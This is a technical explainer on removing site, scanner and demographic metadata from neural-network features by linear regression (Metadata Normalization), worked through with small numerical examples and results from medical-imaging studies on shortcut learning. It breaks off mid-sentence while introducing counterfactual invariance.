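# Regressing metadata out of neural-network features, and whether it reduces shortcut learning

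## Metadata, shortcuts and the idea of regressing out a confounder

Regressing metadata out of neural-network features is a machine-learning technique that aims to keep a network's predictions from depending on incidental facts about a sample, such as the hospital that took a scan or the patient's age. Features are the numbers a network computes between image and prediction. The technique uses linear regression to estimate how much of each feature can be predicted from the metadata, then subtracts that part and passes on the rest. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built this subtraction into a network layer in *Metadata Normalization*, and several variants have followed. The technique is meant to help networks predict better on data from elsewhere and spread their errors more evenly across groups of people, but it may not do so even if the subtraction removes what it should.

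### Networks that learned the hospital or the scanner

The classic example comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on radiographs from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. Software labeled the images using radiologists' reports, marking 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

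Other numbers in the study suggest that the network was relying on differences between hospitals, though a drop like that could have had other causes. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score of 0.931 can exceed both only because the pooled test also compares patients across hospitals, where knowing the source of an image helps a great deal. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Another network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

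Zech and colleagues then drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Overall, 5% of patients in each cohort had pneumonia. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on data from those two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases (the confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the direction of the change is clear.

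A shortcut cue can be much subtler than a different hospital. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which fires laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that comes back. Each of their 295 subjects, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, was imaged on one of two scanners of the same model. Even after the researchers corrected the images for known artefacts, a network could tell the two scanners apart with an AUC of 1.0. They then trained disease classifiers on samples with chosen levels of correlation between scanner and disease. Classifiers trained with no correlation did about equally well on every test mix. Those trained with a correlation of magnitude 0.5 did well only on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one in the same direction, and their AUC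 fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. Some bias was already visible at 0.25. The two scanners were different versions of the model, so differences between individual machines may not explain the whole effect.

Bender and colleagues created their correlation by sampling, but such correlations also arise in hospital data without deliberate sampling. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) examined liver scans in which cirrhosis accounted for 38%, 61% and 52% of the examinations on three MRI scanners.

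### The terms

A neural network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those it receives and passes them on. A *feature* is one number that a layer computes for each sample. *Metadata* are known facts about a sample that are neither the network's input nor its target, such as the site, the scanner, age, sex, or the skin tone of a person in a photograph.

A *confounder* is a variable related to both the input and the label, which can create a misleading association between them. Hospital was a confounder in the pneumonia data because it was detectable in the image and associated with the diagnosis. In the cohort with equal pneumonia rates, it was still detectable but was no longer a confounder. What counts as a confounder depends on the question. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, give the example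 of schizophrenia and substance abuse, which often occur together and both affect the brain's grey matter. Substance abuse is the confounder for a researcher who wants to detect schizophrenia, and the roles are reversed for one who studies substance abuse. They add that a researcher who wants only accurate predictions, in a population where the association holds, may have no reason to remove the confounder.

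A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when its link to the label changes. The direct way to look for one is a *changed-link test*, which evaluates the model on data where the metadata and the label are related differently than in training. Bender and colleagues ran such a test.

A network can carry information that its predictions do not use, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes for scanner, hospital and demographic information. Finding scanner information in the features is much easier than showing that predictions use it, and researchers find it almost everywhere. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 large pretrained networks for tissue images, with data from 34 medical centres, and found that all were sensitive to technical differences such as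 laboratory procedure and scanner hardware. The photoacoustic classifiers trained on the balanced data still held scanner information in their early layers, but their predictions stayed stable. In the liver study, a simple classifier could recover the scanner from every set of features that Pritha and colleagues tried, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998, but the strength of that signal did not predict how well a model did on an unseen scanner.

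### Regression and the residual

Take *N* samples and one feature. Write the feature's values as a column of *N* numbers, f. Put the metadata in a table X with one row per sample and one column per variable, plus a column of ones so that the regression can fit an average level. The general linear model is then

f = Xβ + r

Here β holds one coefficient for each column of X, Xβ is the part of the feature that the metadata predict, and r is the *residual*, the part left over. Least squares chooses the β that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. As long as no column of X is a combination of the others, the solution has a closed form:

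β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf

*Residualization* subtracts Xβ from f to give the residual r. On the samples used to fit β, r has exactly zero correlation with every metadata variable.

When the metadata is a single yes-or-no variable, such as which of two hospitals an image came from, the best prediction for each sample is the average at its own hospital, and the residual is the sample's value minus that average. Suppose a feature averages 7 at Mount Sinai and 4 at NIH. A Mount Sinai image with the value 9 and an NIH image with the value 6 both have a residual of 2, and a later layer can no longer use the difference in averages to tell the hospitals apart.

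The residual is the part of the feature that the metadata cannot predict linearly, so it can still depend on the metadata nonlinearly. For example, if a metadata variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the feature is its square, the best-fitting straight line is flat. The regression then subtracts only the feature's average, even though the metadata completely determine the feature.

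Lu and colleagues call this model a "Generalized Linear Model" in their introduction and a "general linear model" when describing the method. In statistics, generalized linear models are a wider family that includes logistic regression and relates the outcome to the predictors through a link function. Lu and colleagues use the ordinary regression above.

### Confound regression before neural networks

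Brain researchers applied this regression to tables of measurements well before anyone put it inside a network. Software reduces an MRI scan to numbers, such as the cortical thickness or volume of a brain region. The researcher regresses each number on age, sex or scanner site, keeps the residuals, and trains a classifier on them. Snoek and colleagues call this confound regression. Sampaio, Tassi and colleagues (2024), in *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection*, used it on 170 thickness and volume measures per person. They estimated the effects of age and sex in 1,109 healthy young adults, then subtracted those effects from the measurements of the same adults and of 550 other people scanned at seven other sites.

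The results of confound regression depend on how strongly the confounder and label are correlated. Snoek and colleagues cite a Huntington's disease study by Kostro and colleagues (2014), who found that removing scanner site substantially reduced classification accuracy, but only when site and disease were correlated in the data.

The residuals also depend on which samples are used to fit the regression. Researchers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. In each round, they should estimate β on the training folds only and use the same β to compute residuals for the held-out fold. If they regress the whole dataset before splitting it, the test samples influence the features that the classifier learns from.

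Leaks of this kind normally make a classifier look better than it is, but this one can make it look worse. Snoek and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confounder. In some analyses, accuracy fell significantly below chance when they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset at once, but not when they fitted the regression within each fold. Roughly, this happens because regression on the full sample forces each feature's correlation with brain size to exactly zero. Since brain size is closely correlated with sex (about 0.63), this also pushes the feature's correlation with sex towards zero. If the feature then happens to be higher in men among the training participants, it tends to be lower in men among the rest, so a classifier trained on the first group misclassifies the second.

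More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, found the same pattern when they regressed brain size and age out of brain-activity recordings from 377 people. Whole-dataset regression pushed the estimated accuracy of predicting sex close to chance. Regression within cross-validation folds gave estimates closer to the performance on 54 held-out people. That group is small and may have been easy to classify, since most of the models did better on it than cross-validation had suggested.

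When the regression is fitted only on the training folds, zero correlation is no longer guaranteed in the held-out samples. More and colleagues found leftover correlations with brain size when they applied the training coefficients to new people. Fitting on the training folds is still standard practice. For example, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, a study from January 2026, estimated the regression on the training split of each fold and applied it to the held-out data. This rule does not prevent every failure, and a regression can even add usable information about the confounder to the features (confound leakage).

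### From pixels to features

Confound regression needs a table in which each column means the same thing for every person. Hippocampal volume meets this requirement, but the brightness of a given pixel does not, because that pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on lung in the next. Regressing the pixel's brightness on hospital would remove the average difference between hospitals at that spot. It would leave whatever varies in position, shape or texture, including a metal token that technicians place slightly differently each time. Lu and colleagues rule out regression on raw images because a linear model of single pixels cannot represent how neighbouring pixels are related.

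Corrections designed for a particular scanner do not solve the problem either. Bender and colleagues repaired signals from broken sensors, filtered out noise patterns and aligned the depth of the skin. This reduced a measure of the images' dependence on the scanner from 0.440 to 0.189, where zero means no dependence, but their network still identified the scanner without error.

Features from the later layers of a network are closer to the old table of measurements. Early layers detect edges and small patterns at particular places. Later layers combine these over increasingly large areas, so a late feature can measure how much of a pattern the whole image contains, regardless of where it appears. Lu and colleagues proposed fitting the linear model to these later features, and their Metadata Normalization (MDN) layer does so batch by batch during training.

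The analogy with brain volumes is loose in two respects. First, an anatomist decided what a hippocampal volume measures, but nobody decides what a network's feature measures. The feature changes with every training step, so the regression coefficients have to change too. Second, the regression can remove a shift in the averages of the late features, but a hospital's effect on those features may not take that form, so this has to be tested by experiment.

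### Measuring what remains

Ordinary correlation is of little use for checking the result, since the regression sets it to zero on the fitted samples whatever else remains. Lu and colleagues therefore report the *squared distance correlation*, or dcor², between a layer's features and the metadata. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced distance correlation in 2007, in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*. It works with distances between samples, in these steps:

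1. Compute the distance between the features of every pair of samples and write the results in an *N* × *N* table. Make a second table in the same way from the metadata.
2. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and add the mean of the whole table.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the products. This gives the squared distance covariance, dCov².
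4. Rescale it: dcor²(f, X) = dCov²(f, X) / √(dCov²(f, f) · dCov²(X, X)).

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when samples far apart in their metadata also tend to be far apart in their features. Zero means that the metadata and features are independent, with no linear or nonlinear relationship between them. In the earlier example, where the feature is the square of the metadata variable, the ordinary correlation is 0 and dcor² is about 0.32.

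Lu and colleagues read a low dcor² as a sign that the metadata have less effect on the features "and hence the model". The claim about the features follows from the definition, but the claim about the model does not, because dcor² describes only what the features contain. Only a changed-link test shows what the predictions depend on, which is also why a readable scanner signal does not prove a shortcut.

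A distance correlation of zero means independence only for the whole population, and a study has only a sample. Székely and Rizzo (2013) explain in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* that the sample distance covariance is never negative, so chance fluctuations cannot cancel out around zero, and independent data score above it. With only two samples that differ in both features and metadata, dcor² is always 1. For a single feature and a single metadata variable, a value of 0.05 may be chance on 50 scans but is a real trace of the metadata on 5,000. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs the same number of samples for both, and preferably a baseline obtained by shuffling the metadata among the samples many times and recomputing the score each time. Bender and colleagues did this with 1,000 shuffles for the related measure they used on their scanners.

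## The regression layer, step by step

An MDN layer sits between two ordinary layers of a network. It takes the previous layer's features and the metadata of the same samples, and passes a residual for each feature to the next layer. Lu and colleagues run the regression separately for each feature, so a layer with 84 features needs 84 regressions on the same metadata. The MDN layer has no weights to train, because its coefficients come directly from the least-squares formula.

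### From feature to residual

Putting the formula for β into r = f − Xβ gives the whole operation in one line:

r = f − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf = (I − P)f, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column of numbers unchanged. P depends only on the metadata. Multiplying a feature by P gives the part that the metadata predict, and multiplying it by I − P gives the rest.

Take six scans, three from a site coded −1 and three from a site coded +1, with the feature values 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the column of ones for the moment. With a single metadata column, β is the sum of the products of site code and feature, divided by the sum of the squared codes:

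β = (−1 − 2 − 3 + 5 + 6 + 7) / 6 = 12 / 6 = 2

| Site code | Feature f | Predicted part Xβ | Residual r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| +1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| +1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The two sites had averages of 2 and 6, and now both average 4. Differences between scans from the same site are untouched.

Adding the column of ones would also remove the common average of 4 and leave −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1. The slope would stay at 2 because the site codes add up to zero. But if the sites were coded 0 and 1 and the column were missing, β would be 6 and the residuals 1, 2, 3, −1, 0, 1. The site averages would then be 2 and 0, so the sites would still differ. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) includes a constant column in X.

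Geometrically, the six feature values are the coordinates of one point in a six-dimensional space, with one axis per scan. The multiples of the site codes form a line in that space. P moves the feature to the nearest point on the line, Xβ, and the residual is the perpendicular from Xβ to the feature. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the feature (124) is the sum of the squared lengths of Xβ (24) and the residual (100). With several metadata columns, the line becomes a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace, and the residual is perpendicular to all of it.

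Repeating the same regression therefore changes nothing, and a feature with no component along the metadata is unchanged. Each independent metadata column also removes one dimension. With as many independent columns as samples, the metadata can reproduce any feature exactly, so the residual is zero. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, points out that this happens in practice when a network computes the exact projection inside each batch and the batch has fewer samples than metadata columns.

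Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020) put this projection inside a network a year before Lu and colleagues, in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, but for a different purpose. Their model adds the output of a deep network to an ordinary regression on known variables. The projection keeps the network from duplicating the regression's linear effects, so that a reader can interpret the coefficients. *findr* (2026) does the same in a model of credit risk. In both models, the linear effect of the known variables still reaches the prediction through the regression term, whereas MDN removes it.

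### The batch version

Networks train on small batches of samples and adjust their weights after each batch. Each adjustment changes the features, so up-to-date values for all *N* training samples are never available at once. Repeating the full regression on each batch of *M* samples would require inverting a matrix every time and estimating β from few samples.

Lu and colleagues avoid the repeated inversion by splitting the formula in two. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ involves only the metadata, which do not change during training. Only Xᵀf involves the features, and it is a sum over samples, which a batch can estimate. Write Z for the metadata rows of the batch and h for its feature values. The procedure is then:

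1. Before training, compute (XᵀX)⁻¹ once from the metadata of all *N* samples.
2. For each batch, compute Zᵀh and multiply it by *N*/*M*, which scales the batch sum up to the size of the full dataset.
3. Multiply by the stored inverse: β = (*N*/*M*)(XᵀX)⁻¹Zᵀh.
4. Subtract Zβ from h and pass the result to the next layer.
5. Add β to a running average, for use in testing.

This takes little memory. With three metadata columns and 84 features, the layer stores a 3 × 3 inverse and 252 coefficients. Lu and colleagues say a network with MDN takes about as long to train as one without it. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists longer training among the layer's drawbacks, but neither paper gives timings.

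The estimate of β can be far off. Suppose a batch holds only the two scans with features 6 and 7. Both have site code +1, so Zᵀh is 13. Multiplying by *N*/*M* = 3 and dividing by 6 gives β = 6.5 instead of 2. The residuals are −0.5 and 0.5 instead of the 4 and 5 from the full regression. A batch with one scan from each site gives a closer estimate, between 1 and 3. Over all 15 possible pairs of scans, β averages exactly 2 but ranges from −2.5 to 6.5. These errors shrink as batches grow.

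The batch of 6 and 7 contains only one site, so it cannot show whether the values are high because of the site or because the feature is high everywhere. A column of ones does not help because it is identical to the site column in this batch, so an exact regression would have no unique solution. MDN's stored inverse still produces coefficients, but both are 6.5, so the layer subtracts 13 from each scan's value and leaves residuals of −7 and −6 instead of 0 and 1.

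The stored inverse works well only if the mix of data sources in the batch resembles the mix in the data used to compute the inverse. In an experiment on brain scans from three sources, Lu and colleagues filled each batch with ten people from every diagnostic group of every source, so that no source was missing. But this sampling changes the proportions, and unless the stored inverse reflects the new ones, the coefficients will be too large for the sources that the batches over-represent.

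Lu and colleagues keep a running average of β for use in testing. After each batch, the new average is η times the batch's β plus (1 − η) times the old average, where η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1 and the average is 2, a bad batch with a β of 6.5 moves the average only to 2.45. The average lags behind the current features because it still includes coefficients from earlier versions of them.

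After training, the weights are fixed and the layer uses the final average for every new sample. A scan from the second site with the value 6.4 gets the residual 4.4, whichever scans are tested alongside it. Rügamer shows that if the layer instead computed a fresh projection for each test batch, each prediction would depend on the other samples in the batch, and the variance this adds would shrink only in proportion to one over the batch size. Stored coefficients avoid this problem but create a smaller one, which Vento and colleagues also list. The network trains on residuals from one set of coefficients and is tested on residuals from another.

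### The effect on training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. It relies on the gradient, which states how much the loss would change if each value in the network changed slightly. Write g for the gradient with respect to the residuals. Changing one scan's feature also changes β, and through β the residuals of the other scans. If the software takes this into account, the gradient with respect to the original feature values is

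(I − P)g

The gradient thus goes through the same projection as the feature and loses any part that is linear in the metadata. In the six-scan example, if every value at the second site rises by 10 and every value at the first falls by 10, β rises from 2 to 12. The layer subtracts the whole change, so the residuals are still 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5. The loss is unchanged, so moving the sites apart in this way does not help training.

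The projection also alters gradients unrelated to site. If g is 3 for the first scan and 0 for the other five, the projection changes it to 2.5 for the first scan, −0.5 for the other two at that site and 0.5 for the three at the second site. Its average is then 0.5 at both sites, so a small step along it would shift both site averages equally.

This is the main difference between an MDN layer and a regression on finished features. Vento and colleagues describe training with an MDN layer as a nested optimization, in which the network minimizes its prediction loss on the condition that β is always the least-squares solution for the current features. If the software holds β fixed while updating the weights, the gradient is g. Training can then increase the difference between sites, which the next regression has to remove again. The variant Vento and colleagues propose holds β fixed in this way.

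The metadata part of the gradient cancels exactly only when the regression is exact. When β is estimated from a batch, some of that part can remain. Lu and colleagues add the label to the regression when it is correlated with the metadata. This does not undo the cancellation, but the residuals may then stay correlated with the metadata. The projection blocks only linear effects. *deepregression* (2021), which describes software for the models of Rügamer and colleagues, notes that a network can still learn interactions between the projected variables.

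The projection removes any benefit from encoding site linearly, but it does not stop the earlier layers from doing so, because the loss does not depend on how much site information the feature contains before the subtraction. This makes it risky to switch the layer off after training. Rügamer argues that the projection can be switched off at test time once the network has learned features perpendicular to the known variables, and found in a simulation that doing so gave the best predictions. But the simulation drew the known variables independently of the network's other inputs, so there was no reason to expect the features to be related to them, whereas a scan carries traces of its scanner. In the six-scan example, switching the layer off would give the next layer values from 1 to 7 when it had trained on values from 3 to 5.

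The projection may also slow training. In Rügamer's simulations, networks with the exact projection needed more iterations than networks without it, and the gap grew with the number of known variables. With ten variables, the projected networks needed several times as many iterations, even with 1,000 samples. Rügamer cautions that many other factors can affect how fast training converges.

### Comparison with batch normalization

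Lu and colleagues present MDN as a relative of batch normalization, a standard layer that also works batch by batch but does not use metadata. Batch normalization subtracts the batch average from each feature, divides by the batch standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026, *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*).

The six scans' values average 4, with a standard deviation of about 2.16. Before the learned scale and shift, batch normalization turns these values into −1.39, −0.93, −0.46, 0.46, 0.93 and 1.39. Every scan from the first site is below zero and every scan from the second is above it, so a later layer can separate the sites as easily as before.

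Doan and colleagues prove that batch normalization also projects the gradient, but along different directions. It removes the part that would raise all values equally and the part that would stretch them all in proportion. Shifting or rescaling all values together therefore can't reduce the training loss, but moving the two sites apart relative to the spread within each still can. Shah and colleagues note that layer, instance and group normalization, which standardize features over other groupings of the values, don't explicitly remove confounders either.

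### Where to put the layer

MDN can follow a fully connected layer or a convolutional layer. In a fully connected layer, each feature is a weighted combination of all the numbers from the layer before. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and produces a grid of values for each filter. MDN treats each position in each grid as a separate feature with its own coefficients. In a small network that Lu and colleagues tested, the second convolutional layer produces 18,432 numbers per image, while the fully connected layer after it produces only 84.

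The objection to regressing raw pixels also applies, less strongly, to fitting a separate coefficient at each grid position, which is a reason to use later layers. Separate coefficients make more sense for brain scans aligned to a common template than for chest X-rays.

Lu and colleagues suggest that linear corrections at several layers in a row may also gradually remove nonlinear effects. Suppose the residuals are −1, 0, 1 at one site and −3, 0, 3 at another. The averages are equal, so a linear regression on site has nothing to remove. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 3. The averages now differ, and a second MDN layer can remove that difference.

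They tested the idea on artificial images made of blurred spots. The brightness of two spots carried the real difference between two classes, and the brightness of a third served as the metadata. With 2,000 images per batch, dcor² between the metadata and the features of the first fully connected layer was 0.479 without any normalization and 0.273 with batch normalization. MDN reduced it to 0.028 when applied after that fully connected layer alone, and to 0.003 when also applied after the convolutional layers. With 200 images per batch, the two placements were about equal (0.189 and 0.181). On photographs of faces, with skin shade as the metadata, the extra layer barely changed dcor², which was 0.08 without it and 0.07 with it.

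Shah and colleagues found much the same on similar artificial images with R-MDN, their variant of the layer, which updates the coefficients recursively. Accuracy depended on where the layer was placed, but it removed the confounder well in every position. Correcting every convolutional layer and the last layer before the class scores gave the best compromise.

The result was different when they classified 10,015 photographs of skin lesions with age as the confounder. Their network, a vision transformer, cuts each image into patches and relates them to one another in 12 successive blocks. Without correction, it had an accuracy of 71% and a dcor² of 0.086. Correcting only the last layer before the class scores gave 69% and 0.048. Correcting every block as well gave 55% and 0.093, or 53% and 0.074, depending on the position within the block. The dcor² values vary too much between test sets to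 rank the three placements, but the loss of accuracy is large. Adding correction layers can therefore greatly reduce accuracy without further reducing the dependence on age. It is safer to start with one late layer and add more only if they help on validation data.

Late placement also has a mathematical advantage. If the class score is a weighted sum of residuals, with no nonlinear step between them, the score has zero correlation with the metadata on the samples used for an exact fit. A ReLU between the MDN layer and the score removes this guarantee, as the example with the two spreads shows. In their network for artificial images, Vento and colleagues placed MDN before the ReLU. In their brain-scan network, they placed it after each ReLU that followed a fully connected layer, and again after the final layer, where it corrects the scores directly.

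### What the layer needs at test time

The layer computes f − xβ for each new sample, where x is that sample's row of metadata, so it needs metadata for every patient or photograph it is used on. A network corrected for skin shade, for example, needs the shade of each new face. Lu and colleagues note that existing models can sometimes extract such metadata from the data, but any mistake then changes the corrected features. In the six-scan example, a scan with the value 5 has a residual of 3 if it comes from the second site and 7 if from the first. Recording the wrong site therefore shifts the residual by 4, twice the range of the correct residuals.

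Sites that were absent from training are harder to correct for. Lu and colleagues give each site a column that holds 1 for scans from that site and 0 for all others, so each coefficient is that site's average. A scan from a new site has 0 in every column, so the layer subtracts nothing. If the new site's features are 8, 9 and 10, the next layer receives those values, although during training it received only values from −1 to 1. For a numerical variable such as age, the layer can apply its coefficient to new values, but the correction relies on the straight line continuing beyond the ages in the training data.

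Coefficients can also be missing within a single dataset. In an experiment on recognizing actions in video, Lu and colleagues used the type of scene as metadata but coded only the 50 most frequent of 282 scene labels, so the layer has no scene coefficient for a clip that shows none of those 50. Their brain-scan experiment avoided the problem because they tested on people from a source that was also in the training data. By contrast, MDN would have no coefficient for a site like the Indiana hospital on which Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia network.

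One option is to collect some unlabeled scans from the new site and use their average feature value as the missing coefficient. For the values 8, 9 and 10, the average is 9 and the residuals become −1, 0 and 1, as at the other sites. But if the new site treats sicker patients, part of that average reflects their disease, and the layer will subtract that part too.

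## When the metadata and the label are correlated

If sick patients are concentrated at one training site, subtracting each site's average from the features removes part of the disease signal along with the scanner's effect.

### An example with eight scans

Suppose site A scans three healthy people and one sick person, and site B scans one healthy person and three sick ones. Code site as 0 for A and 1 for B, code sick as 0 or 1, and let the feature be

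f = 2·site + 1·sick

The scanner at B therefore raises the feature by 2, and the disease raises it by 1.

| Group | Scans | Feature | After regression on site alone | After label-adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, healthy | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Site A, sick | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Site B, healthy | 1 | 2 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Site B, sick | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |

The raw feature averages 2.5 in sick people and 0.5 in healthy people. This gap of 2 is twice the true effect of the disease, because most scans of sick people come from the site with the higher values.

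Plain residualization, which regresses the feature on site alone, overcorrects. The site averages are 0.25 and 2.75, so the regression estimates a site effect of 2.5. The scanner accounts for 2 of that, and the extra sick patients at B account for the other 0.5. After the subtraction, the gap between the sick and healthy averages is 0.75 instead of 1. The healthy person at B, whose value was 2 too high before, is now 0.5 below the healthy people at A.

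When a feature is the sum of a site effect and a disease effect, plain residualization multiplies the true gap by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between site and label. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so three quarters of the gap remains. If ρ were 0.9, 19% would remain, and if it were 1, none would.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the loss on real data with ComBat, a common correction that estimates a shift and a rescaling of each feature for each site. For each prediction task, they drew one sample in which site and label were strongly linked and one in which the two were unrelated. In the linked sample for predicting sex, women made up 95% of one site and 5% of the other.

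| Task | Linked: uncorrected | Linked: site-corrected | Unrelated: uncorrected | Unrelated: site-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from brain scans (average error in years) | 6.20 | 15.93 | 6.31 | 6.04 |
| Sex from brain scans (AUC) | 0.969 | 0.703 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Dementia or mild cognitive impairment (AUC) | 0.813 | 0.638 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Death in hospital from sepsis (AUC) | 0.766 | 0.572 | 0.723 | 0.720 |

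The correction did a great deal of harm when site and label were correlated, but almost none when they were unrelated. In the age-prediction task where site was correlated with age, the corrected model predicted roughly the average age for everyone.

Some of the lost accuracy, though, had come from using site as a shortcut, which the uncorrected models could do because site and label were linked in the test data as well as the training data. The samples in which site and label were unrelated give a rough idea of how well a model can do without the shortcut, although they contain different people. For sex, that figure is 0.918, far above the corrected 0.703, so most of the loss was probably real signal. For dementia, it is 0.709, so more than half of the drop from 0.813 to 0.638 may have come from losing the shortcut.

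### Adding the label to the regression

Lu and colleagues deal with this problem by including the label in the regression:

f = Xβ_X + yβ_y + r

Here y is the column of labels and β_y is its coefficient. The layer estimates β_X and β_y together but subtracts only Xβ_X, so the corrected feature is yβ_y + r. This is label-adjusted regression, and Shah and colleagues use the same formula in R-MDN.

When the regression includes the label, it estimates the site coefficient by comparing scans that have the same label. In the example, the feature is 2 higher at B than at A among both healthy and sick people. The regression therefore estimates a site coefficient of 2, and the corrected feature is 0 for every healthy person and 1 for every sick person. A feature that depended only on the scanner, such as f = 2·site, would lose all its site information with or without the label in the regression.

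The two versions also behave differently when the link changes. Suppose the new patients at A are one healthy person and three sick people, and those at B are three healthy people and one sick person. With the coefficients from training, the gap between sick and healthy people rises from 0.75 to 1.25 in the plain version and stays at 1 in the label-adjusted version.

The layer needs labels only during training. For a new patient, it subtracts the stored Xβ_X and doesn't use β_y. ComBat can also account for the label, but it then needs the label of every new patient, because it rescales each value around an average that depends on the label. Nieto and colleagues point out that this leaks the label into the test data.

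Their own alternative, PrettYharmonize, corrects each test sample once for every possible label, predicts from each version and combines the predictions with a second model. It reduced the error in the linked age task from 6.20 to 4.12 years. But the four sites in that task covered separate age ranges, so guessing each site's average age without using the scan would be off by only about three and a half years, judging by the spread of ages within each site. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the method recovered a real age signal.

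Label-adjusted regression assumes that the scanner shifts healthy and sick scans equally. If the shift in the example were 1 for healthy scans and 3 for sick ones, the regression would still subtract 2 from every scan at B, leaving healthy scans 1 too low and sick scans 1 too high. The method also needs accurate labels, because random labelling errors would move the estimate from 2 towards the 2.5 of the plain version.

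### Two kinds of independence

The label-adjusted feature in the example still has a correlation of 0.5 with site because it equals the label, which has that same correlation. This is intended, since a feature that predicts the disease must be higher on average where the disease is more common.

Plain residualization makes a feature uncorrelated with the metadata across all samples (the linear form of marginal independence), whereas label-adjusted regression aims to remove the correlation among samples that share a label (within-label independence).

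These two regressions are linear counterparts of two fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. *Equalized odds* requires this only among people with the same true label. In the example, a perfect classifier would label one in four people sick at A and three in four at B. This satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, which a classifier could satisfy only by getting some people wrong. Both regressions match only averages, so neither guarantees the full criterion. Experiments are needed to show how the corrections affect errors across groups.

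The choice also affects how to measure success. After a label-adjusted correction, dcor² over all samples should stay above zero if the features predict a label that is linked to the metadata, so the relevant measure is dcor² within each label. Shah and colleagues report this separately for boys and girls in a sex-classification task.

Before MDN, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) had already aimed for features that are independent of the confounder within each label. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, they trained a second network to predict the confounder from the features, and trained the main network to make it fail. They trained the second network only on samples with the same label, or on samples chosen so that label and confounder were unrelated, because they argued that no feature can both predict the label and be independent of a confounder correlated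 with the label.

Their experiments mostly support this choice. In one, the network predicted sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents. Pubertal stage was the confounder, because girls are further along in puberty than boys of the same age. On 400 boys and girls matched for pubertal stage, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two sexes) was 87.3% without correction. It fell to 83.3% when the second network trained on everyone and to 84.3% when it trained only on girls, but rose to 88.5% when it trained only on boys. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of pubertal stages, while few girls were at the early ones. A within-label correction therefore needs a label group in which the metadata vary enough.

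A second experiment estimated bone age from hand X-rays, with sex as the confounder. The average error was 13.8 months without correction and 11.2 months when the second network was trained on boys and girls of matched ages. Training that network on all the children was about as accurate as no correction. These results support the principle of correcting within a label, but they come from adversarial training and do not test regression.

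### Which causal structure calls for which

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give a rule for choosing between the two kinds of independence in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They start from an ideal they call counterfactual invariance, in which the prediction would stay the same if only the metadata were different. For example, a patient would get the same prediction if scanned on a different scanner.

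Ordinary data can't show this directly, because each scan comes from one scanner. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what an invariant predictor would look like in the data. The answer depends on what causes what:

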